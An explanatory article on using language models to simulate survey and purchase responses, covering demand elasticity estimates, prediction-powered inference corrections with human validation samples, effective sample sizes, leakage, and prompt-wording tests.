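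The prompt's wording also affected the result. When Choi and colleagues removed the buyer's persona and the emphasis on price from the purchase prompt, the overall elasticity fell from 0.81 to 0.48. Competitors' prices could also have differed between conditions, because buyers can ask how the product compares with others, and the seller model has to make up an answer unless the prompts supply one. It might describe more expensive competitors when its own product costs more.

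### Fitting simulated demand to real sales

The H&M simulation is the only one of the five with a benchmark of real purchases. The researchers took GPT-5-mini's purchase probabilities for 50 types of customer and fitted them to H&M's online sales. They estimated how common each type was, and adjusted the probabilities with the formula

adjusted log-odds = *a* + *b* × model's log-odds,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The number *a* raises or lowers all the probabilities, and *b* makes the differences between them larger or smaller, as a change in temperature would. Because *b* is positive, the adjustment never changes their order.

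Fitting *a* and *b* to sales data can change the elasticity a great deal. In the paper's example, one type of customer has a 95% chance of buying at $11.99 and a 64% chance at $19.99. Relative to the midpoints, the probability falls by 39% while the price rises by 50%, so the elasticity is about −0.8. Those probabilities are far too high for ordinary browsing, since most people who see a pair of trousers online don't buy them. If the fit gave *a* = −4 and *b* = 1, the probabilities would become 25.8% and 3.2%, and the elasticity would be about −3.1. The firm could also lower predicted sales by assuming that three-quarters of visitors never buy anything, but that would divide both original probabilities by four and leave the elasticity at −0.8. Matching average sales is therefore not enough to determine how customers respond to price.

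For products the researchers had left out of the fitting, the adjustment slightly reduced the average error in predicted daily sales, from 1.44 items to 1.38. A statistical model that used the products' descriptions and images, but not a language model's purchase probabilities, also had an error of 1.44. These errors are for total sales, so they don't show whether the simulated response to price became more accurate.

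H&M also didn't set its prices at random. If the company marked down trousers that were selling badly, its records would make price cuts look less effective than they were. Fitting the simulation to these records would then bring its estimates closer to this understated effect.

Relying on a model's stated probabilities is another source of uncertainty. In the diaper study, the demand curve based on GPT-4o's stated probabilities differed markedly from the one based on its choices.

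The researchers also tested whether their simulator could recommend good prices. After learning from about 73 sales observations, it chose prices that earned more than 90% of the highest possible revenue. A second version of the simulator, fitted to other products, generated both the observations and the revenue, because nobody knows what H&M would have sold at prices it did not charge. If GPT-5-mini is wrong about how shoppers respond to price, both versions could share the error, and the recommended prices would still appear nearly optimal.

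## When can human data correct a simulated estimate?

A small experiment on people could have revealed an error that both versions of the H&M simulator shared. The researchers could also have used it to correct the simulated estimate, even without knowing whether the error came from confounding, focalism or something else.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to do this with predictions from any machine-learning system. When a language model simulates answers to a survey question, the method has four steps:

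1. Simulate an answer for each person in a large group, and average the answers.
2. Ask a small sample of real people the same question, and simulate an answer for each of them too.
3. In the small sample, subtract each person's real answer from the simulated one. The average difference is the simulation's estimated error.
4. Subtract the estimated error from the large group's simulated average.

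As a formula, this is

corrected average = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X*) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*X*) − *Y*],

where *f*(*X*) is the simulated answer for a person with traits *X*, and *Y* is that person's real answer. The first sum runs over the *N* people in the large group and the second over the *n* people in the small sample. Nobody has to interview the large group, because the model needs only a description of each person, which a census can supply.

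In an experiment, the researcher corrects the average in each condition and then takes the difference. In the earlier invented example, the share of shoppers who buy a product falls from 50% at $5 to 30% at $6, but the simulation shows a fall of only 8 percentage points.

| | At $5 | At $6 | Effect of the extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers, large group | 50% | 42% | −8 |
| Simulated answers, people in the experiment | 50% | 42% | −8 |
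| Real answers, people in the experiment | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| Estimated error | 0 | +12 | +12 |
| Corrected estimate | 50% | 30% | −20 |

The corrected effect is −8 − 12 = −20. The simulation adds nothing here, since the experiment alone also gives −20. The simulation helps when the human sample is unusual by chance. Suppose 100 people see the $6 price, and 34 buy because they happen to be keener than most. If the model also predicts more purchases for these people, 45% instead of 42%, the corrected share is 42 − (45 − 34) = 31%. That is closer to the true 30% than the sample's 34%.

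### Why the source of the error does not matter

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, prove in one line that the correction removes bias. If E[*f*] is the expected simulated answer and E[*Y*] is the expected human one, the average simulated answer in the large group estimates E[*f*], and the average difference between simulated and human answers in the small sample estimates E[*f*] − E[*Y*]. Subtracting the second from the first leaves E[*Y*].

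The proof does not depend on why *f* is wrong. If the model simulates wealthier shoppers at $6 than at $5, the same error affects its predictions for both the large group and the people in the experiment, so it cancels. The error also cancels if the model gives too much weight to a rival's price mentioned in the prompt.

The human data must meet stricter conditions. First, the researcher must randomise the treatment among the people. In the earlier example of a market with wealthy and ordinary areas, a firm that corrected its simulation with the shops' records would conclude that price has no effect, because the correction would replace the model's confounding with the market's.

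The human subjects must also come from the population the firm wants to study, and the large simulated group must represent that same population. If the human subjects are students, the corrected estimate describes students, unless the researcher can reweight the sample to match the firm's customers.

Even a perfect correction doesn't remove errors in the human study itself. If respondents only say what they would buy, or guess rival prices from a short description, any bias this causes remains in the corrected estimate.

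*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the human answers used in the correction. A model fine-tuned on those answers would make unusually small errors on them, and the resulting confidence interval would be too narrow. A researcher with few human answers therefore has to divide them between fine-tuning the model and measuring its remaining error for the correction, a trade-off that *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) examines.

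### What the correction costs

The variance of the corrected average is

Var(*f*) ÷ *N* + Var(*f* − *Y*) ÷ *n*.

Simulated answers cost little, so the researcher can make *N* large enough that the first term is negligible. The second term shrinks only if the researcher recruits more people. The correction therefore removes the bias from a precise simulated estimate, but the result has much of the uncertainty of a small human study.

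It can even be less precise than the human answers alone. If the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones, Var(*f* − *Y*) is smaller than Var(*Y*) only when the correlation between them exceeds 0.5. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulation a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average − λ × (simulated average in the human sample − simulated average in the large group).

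A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, so the researcher can choose the one that minimises the variance:

λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) ÷ [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*f*)].

With this weight and unlimited simulated answers, the variance is (1 − ρ²) × Var(*Y*) ÷ *n*, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human answers. The *effective sample size*, the number of people needed for the same precision without a simulation, is *n* ÷ (1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.5, 200 respondents give an effective sample size of 200 ÷ 0.75, or about 267. With 2,000 simulated people instead of an unlimited number, it is about 259.

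Suppose the firm in the invented example recruits 200 people, half for each price. Using only their answers, it would estimate the effect of −20 with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. With a correlation of 0.5 at each price, the correction would reduce the margin to about 11.5 points. Cutting the price would raise revenue if the true effect were stronger than −10, but neither margin is narrow enough to show whether it is. To reduce the margin to 10 points, the firm would need about 354 people without the simulation and 266 with it.

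Simulated answers can improve the human estimate only if they correlate with real answers across people in the same condition. Suppose the model gives every shopper a 42% chance of buying at $6. The simulated average is then the same for the large group and the human sample, so the two cancel and only the human average remains. This happens even if the simulated effect of price is exactly right. Gui and Toubia's original grocery prompts had no personas, so they could not have improved the estimate. Their 50 answers per price differed only because of random sampling, which is unrelated to any real shopper.

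Detailed personas do not guarantee a large gain in precision either. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins whose answers had an average correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they represented. At that correlation, combining the twins' answers with data from 200 human respondents gives only about as much precision as 208 human respondents would alone.

A small study may gain nothing from the weighted correction, because the researcher has to estimate the best weight from the same few people. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data from *n* people, the correlation must be at least 1/√(*n* − 2) before the correction beats human answers alone. At a correlation of 0.2, the study needs at least 27 people.

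### How much have researchers saved?

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply the correction to social science experiments in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. A *mixed subjects design* treats human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as observations that may or may not be informative. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that they added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. In the simple case above, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. A separate application to two large social surveys, with 100 human answers, gained up to 14%.

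Wei and Zhu tested 83 outcomes from two American surveys, one mostly about opinions and the other about health. Conventional statistical models trained on survey data raised the effective sample size for averages by about 7–12%, and language models raised it by less. Gains were also generally smaller for regression coefficients than for averages, so the method may help less with estimating the effect of a price.

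*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives a much more favorable planning example. A researcher has $5,000, and each human answer costs $5 while each simulated one costs a cent. The full budget would pay for 1,000 human participants. Recruiting 970 people and simulating 7,500 more gives the precision of about 1,900 people. But the data are artificial, and van Loon and Kanopka generated the predictions directly from the outcomes, with correlations of roughly 0.77 and 0.64 in the two conditions. Few simulations of individual people achieve correlations close to these.

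Their best design simulates each person's answer under both conditions and averages the differences. Someone likely to buy at $5 is usually also more likely than others to buy at $6, so the average difference varies less than it would if each price were tested on a separate group. The study therefore needs fewer simulated people, but the error in the human sample remains.

The largest reported savings come from conjoint analysis, the method that Brand and colleagues used to estimate willingness to pay. In *Large Language Models for Market Research*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) first simply pooled 50 human answers about COVID-19 vaccines with up to 1,000 simulated ones. Adding simulated answers did not reduce the error in the estimated preferences, and with most models it increased the error. Adding more human answers did reduce it.

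Their own method learns how simulated choices relate to human ones:

1. Take the questions that people have answered, and have the language model answer them too.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the human choice from the product's features and the simulated choice.
3. Apply it to questions that only the language model has answered, which turns each simulated choice into a probability of a human choice.
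4. Fit the usual conjoint model to those probabilities.

If people reject half the vaccines that the language model accepts, the correction turns a simulated "yes" into a probability of about 50% that a person would accept. Wang and colleagues report that this correction reduced the human data needed for a given accuracy by 24.9–79.8%, depending on the language model and prompt. At the upper end, 100 human answers would give the same accuracy as nearly 500 without the correction. A study of sports cars supported the result.

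These savings are far larger than the 13% for moral dilemmas. One possible reason is that a conjoint study varies the product in every question, so the simulation can help by predicting which products people prefer as well as which people are keen to buy. The reduction in error also depends on the language model, and was largest with a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

A researcher with very few human answers might prefer to accept some bias. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats a simulated result as a fixed number of extra respondents. A simulator is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. Across 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen language models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models' training, they were worth between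 7 and 49 each.

Adding 23 respondents more than doubles a sample of 20 but hardly changes a sample of 1,000. This approach also loses the guarantee for any single question. Half of the best simulator's squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst, and a researcher without human answers cannot tell which questions those are. Bang and colleagues studied the shares of people choosing each answer, so their figures do not show how many respondents a simulated treatment effect is equivalent to.

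### When can a researcher do without human answers?

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, distinguish two uses of a model in economics. In a *prediction problem*, the researcher wants to know how well the model forecasts an outcome, such as whether a bill will pass. The outcomes come from ordinary records, and the researcher can trust the measured accuracy if there is no *training leakage*, meaning the model did not learn from the cases used to test it.

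Leakage is hard to rule out. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description of a set of bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore anything after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330 exactly. It is safer to use a model with published weights and test it on events that happened after its release.

In an *estimation problem*, the researcher uses the model's answers in place of measurements they would otherwise collect, to estimate a quantity such as an average or an effect. Ludwig and colleagues put simulated subjects in this category. Avoiding leakage is not enough for these problems, because even small errors can bias the estimate if they vary with the treatment. In the earlier example, the model predicted exercise to within 1.5 points in each condition but missed the whole effect of a reminder.

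Ludwig and colleagues therefore conclude that only a model that reproduces human answers everywhere could replace people in every study. With any other model, the researcher needs a *validation sample* of human measurements to correct the model's errors. They tested this correction on a model that labelled bills by policy topic, using 250 human labels for every 5,000 bills. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased and more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. However, labelling a bill is easier than predicting a person's answers, because the bill's text contains most of what the model needs.

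A validation sample also limits the harm from trying many prompts. Two prompts can give effects of −8 and −15 without correction, but with correction both estimates are centered on the human effect of −20. A researcher who tries enough prompts can still pick a result that is favorable by chance, but can no longer exploit a prompt's bias.

### Testing across wordings

Researchers without human data often check a result by rewording the prompt. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) found that the usual statistical tests are badly misleading on such data. They wrote 50 versions of a customer's request for sneakers and asked simulated shoppers who had read a request whether they would be interested in the product. They then split the versions into two sets and compared the answers. Both sets described the same product, so a test at the 5% level should have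 found a difference about 5% of the time. In some set-ups, two standard tests found one more than 80% of the time.

The tests treat each persona as independent evidence. But a phrase that makes one simulated shopper keener to buy tends to affect the others the same way, so 50 personas who read the same phrase provide much less evidence than 50 independent people.

Helm and Priebe's alternative treats each pair of wordings as one observation. For each pair, the researcher averages the difference between the two messages over all personas. If the messages are equally appealing, each of these averages is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher therefore flips their signs at random many times. The p-value is the proportion of these trials in which the overall average is at least as far from zero as the original.

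This test keeps false positives at the intended rate under Helm and Priebe's statistical model, however strongly a wording affects all personas at once. But it needs enough wordings to reach the usual 5% significance level. Five pairs allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

A valid p-value still describes only the model's response. In the invented example, the simulated effect under a given wording is

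−20 + 12 + the influence of that wording.

Averaging over many wordings removes the last term but not the +12, which comes from a fact that every wording leaves out. More wordings would make the researcher more certain of −8 without bringing the estimate closer to −20.

Changing the model is a somewhat better check, because Helm and Priebe found that the size and even the direction of an effect could differ between models of the same family. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but their agreement is only weak evidence that an estimate is right. In Bang and colleagues' study, all sixteen models together were only as informative as 25 respondents, barely more than the best model alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

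### A new product or policy

These guarantees all require some human answers. Without them, there is nothing to measure in the third step of the correction, and the simulated answers would look the same whether the true effect was −8 or −20.

Ludwig and colleagues reject several ways around this. Assuming that the model makes no errors is hard to defend, given its known errors on other tasks. Researchers also can't assume that different prompts or models make independent errors that average out, because they share so much training data. Studying the model's own answers instead makes the estimate correct by definition, but the estimate is then no longer about people.

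Data on a similar product can help under the further assumption that the simulated difference between the two products is close to the human one. Bang and colleagues describe an *anchor*, which starts from a known human result and adds the simulated difference between the old question and the new one. Suppose an extra dollar lowers purchases of an existing juice by 20 points among people and by 8 in the simulation. If the simulated effect for a new flavour is −10, the anchored estimate is −20 + (−10 + 8) = −22.

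Anchoring works well if the simulation makes nearly the same error for both juices. When the two errors are equally large on average, anchoring improves on the raw simulation only if the correlation between them exceeds 0.5. A firm cannot check this for a product that nobody has tried. Brand and colleagues found that fine-tuning on laptop data made several estimates for tablets worse, which suggests that even products that share many features may not be similar enough.

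A firm with many products can get a stronger guarantee about its simulation by choosing at random which products to test with people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Manning and Horton defined a complete set of games, tested a random sample with people, and used the results to estimate the model's accuracy over the whole set. A firm with 400 products could test a random 40 and estimate the simulation's average error across all 400, even if the model had memorised reviews of some. It would not learn the error for any particular untested product, or for a product outside the 400.

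For many new products, a firm can collect human data by describing the product to a few hundred people at randomly assigned prices. Such data are harder to get for a national policy. A minimum-wage trial with a sample of employers, such as Horton's, leaves the wider market unchanged, so it cannot measure the simulation's error in predicting the labour market under a national law.
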